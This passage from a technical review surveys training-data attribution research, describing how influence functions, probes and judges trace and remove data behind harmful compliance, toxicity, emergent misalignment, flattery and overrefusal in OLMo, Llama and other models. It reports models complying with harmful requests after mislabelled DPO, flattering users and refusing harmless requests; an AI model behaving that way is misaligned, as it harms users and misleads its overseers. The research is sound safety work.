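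The number of deleted examples alone can't explain that second result. Llama Guard also had 57 unsafe exchanges in its top 100, yet the requests still succeeded 10 times out of 20 after retraining. DABUF may have found the examples that mattered most, which would fit the finding by Paulo and colleagues that a classifier can be better at recognising bad examples without being better at choosing which to delete. But the test used only 20 prompts and had no control with random deletions, so the experiment needs repeating.

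Short answers were easier to trace. Pan and colleagues added 150 biographies of female doctors, falsely labelled as nurses, to 10,000 ordinary ones and traced the model's one-word answers directly. For Llama 3 8B, 61 of the top 100 examples were false labels. Deleting those 100 reduced the model's gender gap in recognising doctors only from 16 percentage points to 14, compared with 4 for a model trained without the false labels. For Gemma 2 9B, deleting a similar number reduced the gap from 8 points to 2, the same as with clean data. How many false labels can remain without widening the gap evidently varies by model.

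### Attribution compared with simpler methods

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several attribution methods with alternatives that need less computation, using the same tasks. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers then made this task harder by adding examples in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over several datasets. The score combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and 1 is perfect.

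| Method | Type | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Similarity of internal activations | Simple comparison | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Gradient similarity | Attribution | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| LESS, a refined form of gradient similarity | Attribution | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | Attribution | 0.61 | 0.33 |

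Refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but they cut EK-FAC's score almost in half. A refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same request and share much of their vocabulary, and the attribution methods often failed to tell them apart. A filter based on such scores would delete many of the refusals that teach a chatbot to behave safely, much as the safety judge used by Reddy and colleagues seems to have done. EK-FAC also required too much computation for the researchers to run it on a model with 8 billion parameters.

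Attribution did better at tracing facts. The researchers replaced names in the training text, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a search for matching words would no longer find the right passages. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a standard keyword search found 24% of the relevant passages in its top 50 results, EK-FAC found 49%, comparing activations found 55%, and gradient similarity found 58%. Comparing activations, a simple method, was again close to the best. The better results for facts fit O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

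Gradient similarity was also weak at choosing useful training data. When Jiao and colleagues used it to select instruction data for three standard tests, it took about 11 times as much computation as random selection and gave slightly lower scores on all three. No method was best at everything. A developer who wants to remove recognisably unsafe examples should start with a good classifier, and turn to attribution when the harmful examples don't look harmful or when deleting the obvious ones hasn't stopped the behaviour.

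### Suppressing influential words

*IF-GUIDE* began with the usual method. It trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find the passages that most encouraged toxic output, deleted them and trained the model again. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

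They traced part of the problem to common words, as Pan and colleagues had. Their solution was to subtract the average gradient of harmless text from the average gradient of toxic text before computing the scores:

score = (g_toxic − g_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Features common to both kinds of text, such as punctuation and the word "the", then largely cancel out. They also scored each token separately, so that one slur in a long article would not cause the whole article to be selected. They selected about 2% of all tokens.

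According to the researchers' conference slides, deleting even these tokens was ineffective. So the researchers kept the tokens and reversed their effect on training. Training normally rewards a model for giving the next token a high probability, but for the selected tokens it penalised the model for doing so.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction error is perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

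| Training method | Average worst toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 18.7 |
| Deleting text with banned words | 0.458 | 18.5 |
| Deleting text that a toxicity classifier flagged | 0.375 | 18.6 |
| DPO after ordinary training | 0.437 | 19.1 |
| Penalising influential tokens | 0.118 | 22.2 |

The classifier that scored the output also selected the toxic text that defined the target, which could exaggerate the method's benefit. But when a different classifier, trained to detect subtler prejudice, scored the output, average worst toxicity still fell from 0.548 to 0.245, compared with 0.404 for the filter based on a toxicity classifier. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from influence scores, because the two filters in the table only deleted text, whereas the new method trained against it. Penalising the words that an ordinary classifier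 flagged might work nearly as well.

The model still seems to represent toxicity despite the penalty. When the researchers found the direction in its activations that separates toxic from harmless prompts and pushed the activations towards the toxic end, the model produced highly toxic text for every prompt. As in the 4chan experiment, a model that represents toxicity clearly may be easier to steer both away from it and towards it.

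Fine-tuning pretrained models with the same penalty also reduced toxicity, by a factor of 3 to 5, with almost no effect on fluency. By contrast, penalising the tokens throughout pretraining raised Pythia-1B's prediction error by 19%. If these results hold for larger models, a developer who knows which tokens to suppress would do better to apply the penalty after pretraining. Developers can also use a small model to select the tokens to penalise in a larger one. Scoring a billion tokens on one high-end processor took 145 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts.

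### Rewriting influential answers

Influence scores might fail in practice because they pick the wrong examples, or because deleting the right ones has too little effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to rank the supervised fine-tuning data of four open models (1 to 7 billion parameters) by its influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed 2.5% of the data in several ways and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the examples in the same order.

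Some of the highest-ranked examples make obvious sense. In one that encouraged declining, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant said it couldn't provide it. In one that discouraged declining, the user asked about two obscure pieces of music, and the assistant gave a confident but vague reply.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight did not help. This agrees with earlier studies, including Rosser and Lee's filtering of OLMo's training data. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and replaced the answers, the models changed as intended. Training on refusals made the models refuse more often, and training on answers that went along with the question made them refuse less. Rewriting the selected examples had a much larger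 effect than rewriting random ones.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the results on two safety tests, where higher scores are safer. Without any changes, the model scored 79% on WildJailbreak and 84% on HarmBench.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
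| Delete examples thought to weaken refusal | 78% | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Double the weight of examples thought to strengthen it | 78% | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Rewrite the strengthening examples as refusals | 88% | 80% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrite the strengthening examples as compliance | 33% | 35% | 42% | 63% |

The ranking contains some information, because rewriting the selected examples as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by nine points, while rewriting random examples raised it by less than one. The choice of examples mattered less when the new answers were harmful. Putting compliant answers in a random 2.5% of the data lowered the WildJailbreak score almost as much as putting them in the selected 2.5%.

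Redundancy would explain why rewriting works where deletion fails. If many other examples teach the same behaviour, deleting a few leaves the rest to teach it, but rewriting turns those few into examples of the opposite. A successful rewrite therefore does not show that the original answers caused the behaviour, and Luo and colleagues treat the scores only as a guide to where new answers will have the most effect. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to fix a chatbot, but it does not explain why the chatbot misbehaved.

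The most effective rewriting improved safety but also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 52% to 25%. Rewriting random examples as refusals barely changed that score. Luo and colleagues suspect that their target, a broad mixture of refusals, was too general, and consider the method unready for safety training until its target can be made narrower.

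## OLMo 2: harmful compliance traced to preference data

When Luo and colleagues deleted influential examples from OLMo 2 7B's supervised fine-tuning data, the model's refusals hardly changed. Deletion worked much better on the same model's preference data. In a study for Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found that DPO had made the model comply with certain harmful requests. They removed 8% of the preference pairs, repeated DPO, and cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the study is a more realistic test than most attribution experiments.

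### Harmful requests with a word limit

One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT model, saved just before DPO, and the DPO model both refused every time. When the prompt also set a 50-word limit, the SFT model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time.

Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They took 120 harmful requests from it that included an instruction about length, tone or format, generated 100 answers to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge them. Harmful answers rose sharply between the SFT and DPO models, but only when the prompt included the formatting instruction, so a developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed the rise. It was even larger in OLMo 2 32B and also appeared with a separate set of more naturally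 worded prompts.

Because the Allen Institute publishes OLMo 2 from both before and after DPO, Xiao and Aranguri knew that DPO had changed the behaviour. They therefore had to search only about 378,000 preference pairs instead of trillions of tokens.

### Matching changed answers to preference pairs

They looked for pairs that would push the SFT model in the direction in which DPO had actually moved it. To do this, they represented both the change in behaviour and each pair as vectors of the SFT model's internal activations:

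1. Grok 4, a model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests where the DPO model complied with the formatted version but refused the plain one, and the SFT model refused both.
2. For each of these, they ran the SFT model over the two models' answers to the formatted request and averaged its activations over each answer. They subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe, b.
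3. For each preference pair i, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred answer. This gives a vector d(i).
4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

score(i) = b · d(i) / (|b| |d(i)|)

A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. Pairs with high scores should push the model towards harmful compliance, and those with low scores away from it. The five highest scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.59, and the five lowest from −0.63 to −0.57.

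They checked the probe before using it by steering the SFT model with it. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly more often with those without one. The probe had therefore captured something more specific than harmful content in general.

### Retraining on corrected data

Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by changing the preference data and repeating DPO from the SFT model. The reductions below are relative to a model they retrained on the unchanged data.

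| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Keep those pairs but swap their labels | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests, slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in school mathematics |

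These changes reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The rate of harmful answers fell to 37% of its original level after the first change, 22% after the second and 16% after the third.

They compared the probe with two other rankings. In one, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the researchers ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was. The other adapted LESS, the refined gradient-similarity method in the DATE-LM comparison, to preference pairs. Filtering with any of the three rankings reduced the behaviour. When each method removed 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced it most, and the amount of data can't explain that difference because it was the same for all three. The researchers also ran a control that removed pairs at random, but the 63% is relative to the unfiltered data, so it includes any effect of training on less data.

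When 3,000 pairs were removed, the smallest number tested, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. A developer willing to lose only a few thousand pairs therefore has no reason to choose the probe except its lower cost.

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100, a high-end processor, and cost roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures exclude the work of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated and scored 3.2 million answers, 100 from each of two models to each of two versions of 8,000 requests. The judge scored only about 756,000 answers to rank the training data. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so its cost can be fairly compared with the probe's, but the judge needed none of them. The probe is cheap for a developer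 who already has a good set of prompts or wants to check several datasets for the same behaviour.

The third change in the table is harder to interpret. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models. For each one, the researchers calculated what share of its preferred answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then dropped the four models with the largest shares. They tried four rankings, and each picked a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 differences separately and keeps the closest match. The 84% is therefore probably the best of four attempts. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, it would remove about 37% of the pairs, since each pair contains answers from two models.

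### A labelling error

In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. The top five all involved crude, sexual or mocking material. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels, and some of those labels were wrong too. In one, the preferred answer refused a harmless request for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

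For each prompt, the Allen Institute's team collected answers from several of the 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them using a rubric. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. A refusal can't follow an instruction about tone or length, so a grader that rewards following instructions may grade it lower than a harmful answer in the right format. This is only a guess about GPT-4o's grading, but it would explain why a formatting instruction was enough to make the trained model comply.

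It would also explain why dropping source models worked even though none of those models chose the labels. A model that readily complies with harmful requests supplies many of the harmful answers that the grader then prefers, so removing its answers also removes many of the mislabelled pairs.

If an ordinary filter for harmful text deleted every pair containing a harmful answer, it would also delete the pairs in which the harmful answer was rejected, and those teach the model to refuse. All three rankings avoid this problem because they take both answers and their labels into account.

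Swapping the labels reduced the behaviour more than removing the pairs did, which Xiao and Aranguri take as a sign of systematic mislabelling. The wording of the pairs supports this, but the larger reduction doesn't prove it. As with Luo and colleagues' rewritten answers, swapping would probably increase refusals even if the original pairs had done no harm. The removal experiment is better evidence that the pairs caused the behaviour.

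Tracing succeeded here partly because the responsible pairs showed the behaviour openly. Each contained a harmful request, an answer that complied and a label that rewarded compliance. It also helped that the SFT model already refused these requests, so a model retrained without the misleading pairs could keep refusing. The other 92% of the data could not fully sustain the behaviour on its own. The harmful compliance that remained may come from mislabelled pairs further down the ranking, or from harmless pairs that taught the model to follow formatting instructions closely.

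The preference data was the right place to fix this behaviour, because filtering the pretraining data would have left the faulty labels in place. A developer could correct the grader's rubric to favour refusals of harmful requests, then relabel the affected pairs.

### Probes as simplified influence functions

Xiao and Aranguri's method compares activations and does not estimate what would happen if a preference pair had less weight in training, so it is not obvious why the method should find causes and not just similar text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this by deriving probe methods from influence functions.

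Where an ordinary influence function explains one particular answer, Kowal and colleagues explain a direction v in the model's activations, such as a probe for malicious behaviour. The quantity to explain becomes f = v · a(x), where a(x) is the model's activations on a test prompt x. They call the result Concept Influence. It still requires gradients and the inverse Hessian, but they simplify it in stages:

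1. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores how tightly the rest of the data constrains each parameter.
2. They also ignore how changes to the parameters carry over from the training example to the test prompt. The score is then −v · ∇L, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the activations. It measures whether making the training answer more likely would push the activations along v.
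3. They replace this gradient with a difference in activations, which gives v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]. This score, called projection difference, comes from earlier work on probes for personality traits.
4. They drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(training answer). They call this the vector filter.

Xiao and Aranguri's score closely resembles projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own and adjusts for the length of the vectors. The derivation makes it more plausible that such a score tracks influence but does not guarantee accuracy. Its first two steps discard information that could matter a great deal, and Kowal and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results with the first step.

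The simplifications save a lot of time. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The first two figures don't include the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time | Needs gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | No |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | No |

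The researchers tested all four on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were.

Concept Influence worked best on every dataset. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions when the harmful training data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and the opinions did. They were much less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum has little in common with a malicious answer, so its activations may not point towards malice even if training on it eventually makes the model malicious. OLMo 2 was a much easier case for a probe,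 because the preference pairs responsible for the behaviour and the test prompts both involved compliance with harmful requests.

Using a direction instead of a single answer also helped avoid accidental matches. For one violent answer that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

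Kowal and colleagues also used a real dataset, the OpenAssistant conversations, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. This is encouraging for a method that takes so little compute, but there was little harm to remove. Training on less data may also explain some of the improvement, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

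### Near-perfect scores on planted data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), which combines activations with gradients. RepT joins two vectors to represent each example. The first is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that answer. RepT then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the harmful output.

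RepT's results are far better than those of any method in the DATE-LM comparison. The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. Of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest, 98.8% were harmful, compared with 24% for LESS and 10% for influence functions. In a speed test on the same model, RepT took 22 minutes and influence functions took 20 hours. In a second dataset, RepT also found almost all the examples that contained a hidden cue, while the other methods did little better than chance. In a third test, the researchers added 100 false answers about silver or Canada to 900 ordinary examples. At least 88% of RepT's top 100 were false for each of the three models they tried.

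All of these tests used planted harmful examples, which were much more alike, and much less like the surrounding data, than the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2. The ordinary examples came from a general instruction dataset, so the tests did not focus on telling harmful answers from refusals of similar requests, the distinction that confused the attribution methods in DATE-LM. RepT might cope better, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually start differently and half of its description depends on the first token. The researchers measured only whether RepT ranked the planted examples highest, and did not retrain without them. RepT looks promising for finding a known kind of contamination, but the evidence that it can explain a naturally occurring behaviour is much weaker than the evidence for the OLMo 2 probe.

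### The same fault in OLMo 3's preference data

Xiao and Aranguri had to know about the harmful behaviour before they could build a probe for it. They also tried to discover such behaviours automatically by comparing random chatbot prompts with random preference pairs and grouping those with similar vectors. Some groups contained harmful requests that only the DPO model answered, but the researchers do not claim that this method would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

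In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) developed this idea further using Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find the concepts that appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. These differences were a very good predictor of how the model's answers would change after DPO across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect), and a weaker one for particular kinds of prompt (0.58).

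One of the predicted changes was greater compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes preference pairs that present such a request as fiction, where the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) accepts that pairs like these explain part of the loss of safety. In a separate study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B grew stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict changes in the model's values fairly well from activation differences in the preference pairs, without any training.

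However, DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, which is presumably something the developers wanted. Removing every pair that rewards compliance over refusal would sacrifice that improvement. Of the methods Bhalla and colleagues compared on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the most consistent was to keep the data and adjust the training reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To encourage refusals of harmful requests, the researchers reversed the sign, turning the penalty into a bonus. The model then refused more of these requests and kept most of DPO's gains in general ability. They point out that filtering can only stop the model from learning a behaviour from the data, whereas a bonus can train the opposite behaviour more strongly than the data does.

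They had much less success with narrower behaviours. Some pairs in Dolci reward a peculiar genre of crude fan fiction. The researchers removed the examples that matched its typical wording, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more similar examples in OLMo's SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the habit, and that other preference pairs that encouraged fan fiction strengthened it. Similarly, the SFT model already flattered users a good deal. Adjusting the reward during DPO brought flattery back to about that level, but larger penalties didn't reduce it further, even when they began to damage the model's general ability.

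## OLMo 3: chatbot habits that survived removal of the suspected data

Changing the reward during DPO could not bring OLMo 3's flattery below the level it had reached in SFT. In 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, instead tried deleting the SFT examples suspected of teaching seven habits, such as putting words in bold and telling users that their feelings are valid. For all the habits except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random.

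### Seven habits and four ways of ranking the data

Rosser and Lee started with OLMo 3 7B after midtraining but before any post-training. They trained it on about 25,000 examples from the SFT data for OLMo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This sample was roughly 1% of the data and had the same balance of subjects. Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.3 million examples in the full set, too many for a study that retrains the model after every deletion. Rosser and Lee trained only a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to each layer, and left the model's original weights unchanged.

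They found the habits by questioning the model themselves and by using SURF, a search program described in *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In SURF, a language model writes prompts that combine random features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a one-word answer, and a judge scores the replies for a chosen fault. Features from the highest-scoring prompts then appear more often in the next round.

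The model showed all seven habits more after SFT than before it. It used bold text, validated feelings, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical theories such as utilitarianism, favoured liberal views, favoured the Chinese government's positions, and refused harmful requests while suggesting alternatives. Ettinger and colleagues had already removed SFT examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, but the lean towards the Chinese government remained. To measure each habit, Rosser and Lee asked the model 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

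They ranked the 25,000 examples for each habit in four ways:

- **Language-model judge:** Gemini 3 Flash read every example and scored it from −5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the habit.
- **Probe:** OLMo 3 32B wrote some answers that strongly showed the habit and others that avoided it, and the researchers trained a probe to tell them apart. An example x then scored ŵ · (h(x) − μ), where ŵ is the probe's direction, h(x) is the average activation on the example and μ is the average over the training data.
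- **Activation shift:** Examples scored highly if SFT had changed the model's activations on them in the same direction as on questions that bring out the habit.
- **EK-FAC:** This was the approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used at Anthropic.

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% of each ranking, retrained the adapter from the same starting point and measured the habit again. They repeated this with the top 25%. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random.

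### Targeted and random deletion

The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples (50) contain the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 2,500 examples did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical theories seemed to work, because the model then cited such theories much less. But this model had barely learned to act as an assistant, and it scored like the midtrained model on every other habit too. Researchers can mistake a failed training run for a successful filter unless they also check whether the model still gives usable answers.

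For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted more and more of the data, following the judge's ranking. The habit weakened as the dataset shrank, but it weakened just as much when they deleted examples at random, so the amount of training evidently mattered more than which examples remained.

### A test with a known source

To check whether the rankings were inaccurate, the researchers built a dataset in which they knew the source of the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model and asked it eight general questions 100 times each.

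| Examples deleted | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random 6,000 | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Top 6,000 by EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Top 6,000 by activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Top 6,000 by probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Top 6,000 by language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| All 6,000 harmful examples | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

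The judge and the probe clearly work on this dataset, so their failure on OLMo's habits is not just a programming error. EK-FAC did much worse, beating random deletion by less than two percentage points, which could be chance with about 800 answers per model. It deleted 191 more harmful examples than the activation method, yet the resulting model gave misaligned answers twice as often. As in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the method that found more of the bad examples did not find the ones that mattered most.

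But this test was much easier than the main study. Half the examples were harmful, the harmful ones all gave bad advice on one subject, and the researchers deleted half the dataset. Success here does not show that a method could find 50 relevant examples among 25,000, let alone trace a habit with no distinct source.

The judge's instructions may also have suited the test better than the habits. For every behaviour, the judge had to ignore the topic of an example and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance. These signs suit bad financial advice, which often involves accepting a foolish premise, but not bold text, so the judge may have ranked bold examples lower than a simple search for asterisks would have. The instructions can't explain the whole result, because the probe had no such instructions and also failed.

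### Habits from coding data alone

Rosser and Lee next trained one copy of the midtrained model on only the coding problems in the SFT data, and another on only the reasoning and science problems. Every habit except refusal became stronger in both models, although bold text and validating feelings increased less than after training on the full mixture.

These results largely explain why deletion failed. A developer who deleted every SFT conversation about politics or feelings would still have a large set of programming solutions, and training on those alone is enough to produce a model that leans liberal and presents both sides.

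Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found something similar for the basic ability to answer questions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, they fine-tuned pretrained models on one narrow task at a time, then asked them general questions. A language model compared their answers with those of a model trained on 1,030 varied instructions. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The table shows the results for an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately put any instructions in its pretraining data.

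| Fine-tuning data | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 6.3% |
| Short Python programs | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 21.5% |
| Poems | 21.9% |
| School mathematics | 30.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in verse only when a question resembled its training data, and otherwise wrote ordinary prose. Hewitt and colleagues got a pretrained Llama 2 model to answer questions without further training. They wrote three rules that made it end its answers sooner, made it repeat itself less and changed how often it used 15 particular words. Its score for general helpfulness rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Pretrained models evidently already have much of the ability to answer questions, and many kinds of training can bring it out. The experiment didn't test whether political leanings or a habit of using bold text come out in the same way.

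### The disputed bold-text experiment

Rewriting examples worked for Luo and colleagues where deleting them had not. Bold text is easy to edit this way because a pair of asterisks marks each end. Rosser and Lee removed these markers from the training data and retrained the model, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

If every marker was stripped from all 25,000 examples, this result is hard to explain. The model would have been trained on thousands of plain-text answers, many of which originally had bold.

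A reader who used Claude to quickly repeat the experiment found that, contrary to the original result, removing bold text from the right part of the data did reduce it in the answers. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data, which would make their result much less surprising, though their own description refers to the training data as a whole. The reader also couldn't reproduce the original starting point, where the model used bold in 29% of its answers before SFT and 96% after. In the replication, it was already 69% before SFT. Different questions may explain this gap, and the reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors. Until someone compares the two sets of code, the bold-text experiment is weak evidence that editing SFT data fails.

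### Why refusal could be removed

The refusal results were consistent with SFT teaching the habit directly. The midtrained model rarely refused, and training it on coding problems did not change that. Deleting the highest-ranked examples reduced refusals more than deleting random ones did, and the rankings from the probe and the judge worked best. The probe also took much less compute.

Rosser and Lee then ran the reverse test, adding the top 25% of examples from the judge's and the probe's rankings for refusal to the coding data. The model began to refuse again, and refused more than the model trained on the full mixture without its top 10%. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these examples cause refusals. A control run with the same number of random examples would have made the evidence stronger, because the top 25% is about 6,250 examples and must include many unrelated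 to refusal.

The composition of the data helps explain this success. According to Ettinger and colleagues' figures, three safety datasets supply about 90,000 of the 2.3 million SFT examples, or 4%, so a sample of 25,000 would contain about 1,000 safety examples. If the ranking is reasonably good, deleting 2,500 examples therefore removes nearly all of the safety data, and the remaining data does not train the model to refuse.

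Luo and colleagues barely changed OLMo 2 7B's refusals by deleting data, possibly because they removed only 2.5% of it. EK-FAC may also have selected the data poorly, as it did in the financial advice test.

Of the seven habits, refusal is the one a developer would most want to keep, but a carelessly designed filter could remove much of it by deleting a few per cent of the data.

Deletion can also remove unwanted habits that have a small, distinct source. Murray and colleagues found such a habit in Tulu 3, the Allen Institute's earlier chatbot. Its SFT data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers that correct the mistake. The trained model also corrected people who were right. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not. Training with fewer of these examples reduced the problem, and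 so did adding questions with true premises. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, as the developers wanted.

The lightning-rod error depends on one form of question that few other examples use. A tendency to present both sides can appear in answers to almost any question, so there is no comparable group of examples to delete.

### An assistant character or a signal in all the data

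Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the habits that survived. SFT may teach them through faint signals spread over nearly all the examples, including the coding problems. Or the midtrained model may have already learned one or more assistant characters with these habits, and SFT only made it adopt such a character more consistently. Deletion would fail in either case, and the results from coding data fit both explanations, so those experiments can't distinguish between them.

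A better test is whether the habits appear without any SFT. The midtrained model often goes off topic, which lowers its scores for every habit. Rosser and Lee therefore started its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its midtraining data. Separately, they compared only the answers that a judge considered usable. Each adjustment brought the midtrained model's scores closer to the SFT model's.

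| Habit | Did targeted deletion of 10% beat random deletion? | Did it grow after training on coding alone? | Did the adjustments close the gap without SFT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting both sides | No | Yes | Mostly or fully |
| Citing ethical theories | No, apart from the failed training run | Yes | Mostly or fully |
| Liberal lean | No | Yes | Mostly or fully |
| Lean towards the Chinese government | No | Yes | Mostly or fully |
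| Bold text | No | Yes, but less | Partly |
| Validating feelings | No | Yes, but less | Partly |
| Refusing harmful requests | Yes | No | Partly at most; "Okay" had no effect |

The idea that the model already had an assistant character before SFT is a convincing explanation for the first four habits. SFT seems to have added little to them, so deleting SFT examples could not remove much. The habits looked as if they had been learned in SFT largely because SFT changed how often the model behaved like a chatbot at all.

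The model had many chances to learn such a character during midtraining. According to Ettinger and colleagues' figures, instructions and written-out reasoning made up about 14% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. That portion included 1.45 million documents from Tulu 3's SFT data, almost 60 times as many as Rosser and Lee used for SFT.

But a model does not always show a behaviour that is in its midtraining data. OLMo 3's SFT data reuses safety prompts from Tulu 3, so the midtraining data presumably contained answers to many of the same harmful requests, including refusals. The midtrained model still rarely refused. Perhaps refusals were too rare in the midtraining data, or the model had learned to refuse but needed more than an opening word to start refusing.

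Validating feelings doesn't fit the character explanation well either. In another test, the researchers took answers from the published SFT model, cut them off just before a habit appeared and had both models continue. The results suggested that SFT had taught the model to validate feelings as well as to refuse, yet deleting the suspected data worked only for refusal. It therefore seems likely that validating feelings comes from some form of the spread-out signal, with many mildly sympathetic answers teaching the habit even without the few that use the exact phrase.

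Such a signal could come from the model that wrote the training answers. The Chinese reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote most of the coding answers in OLMo 3's SFT data, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the conversations. If training on a model's general style also passes on some of its other habits, deleting answers by topic would not remove those habits.

### Starting before midtraining

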